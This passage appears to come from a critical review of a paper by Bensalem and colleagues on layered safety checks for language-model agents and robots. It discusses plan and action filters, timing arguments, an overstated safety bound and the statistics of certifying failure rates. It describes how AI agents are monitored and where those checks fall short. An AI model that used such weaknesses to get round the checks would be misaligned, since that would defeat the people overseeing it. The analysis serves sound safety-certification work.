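With the illustrative figures, the probability that a plan ends safely is $0.95\times0.94\times0.96=0.857$, so about one plan in seven would end unsafely. The formula doesn't assume independence, and developers can use it to see which layer needs work.

The argument for layers is based on timing. A check that runs before the robot looks around can't detect that a room is closed, and no check can observe a movement before it begins. This argument is convincing, and it explains why a filter on an agent's plans can't replace one on its actions. The claim that exactly three layers are necessary is weaker. Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that runs its checks in sequence as three layers with hidden boundaries, so no working design could be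 a counterexample. For a refund agent, the control layer would have little to do because the agent has no arm or wheels.

One of their formulas is also wrong. They add the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together and present the result as a lower bound on safety, but they should also subtract the probability that all three fail together. Their result is too high whenever that can happen. In their example, the supposed lower bound is 0.830, but the exact value is 0.826. The exact value also conflicts with the 0.857 from the other formula, although both are meant to describe the same robot. These mistakes do not invalidate the general method, but a real safety case with the same errors would overstate the robot's safety.

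The larger obstacle is measuring the probabilities. Even if episodes were independent, showing with 95% confidence that one layer fails in at most 0.1% of them would take 2,995 episodes without a failure. An agent's steps depend on one another, and the layers may share a language model. Bensalem and colleagues find no existing statistical method that handles all these difficulties together, and they describe their formulas as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. Replacing the language model requires estimating the layers' probabilities again from new runs.
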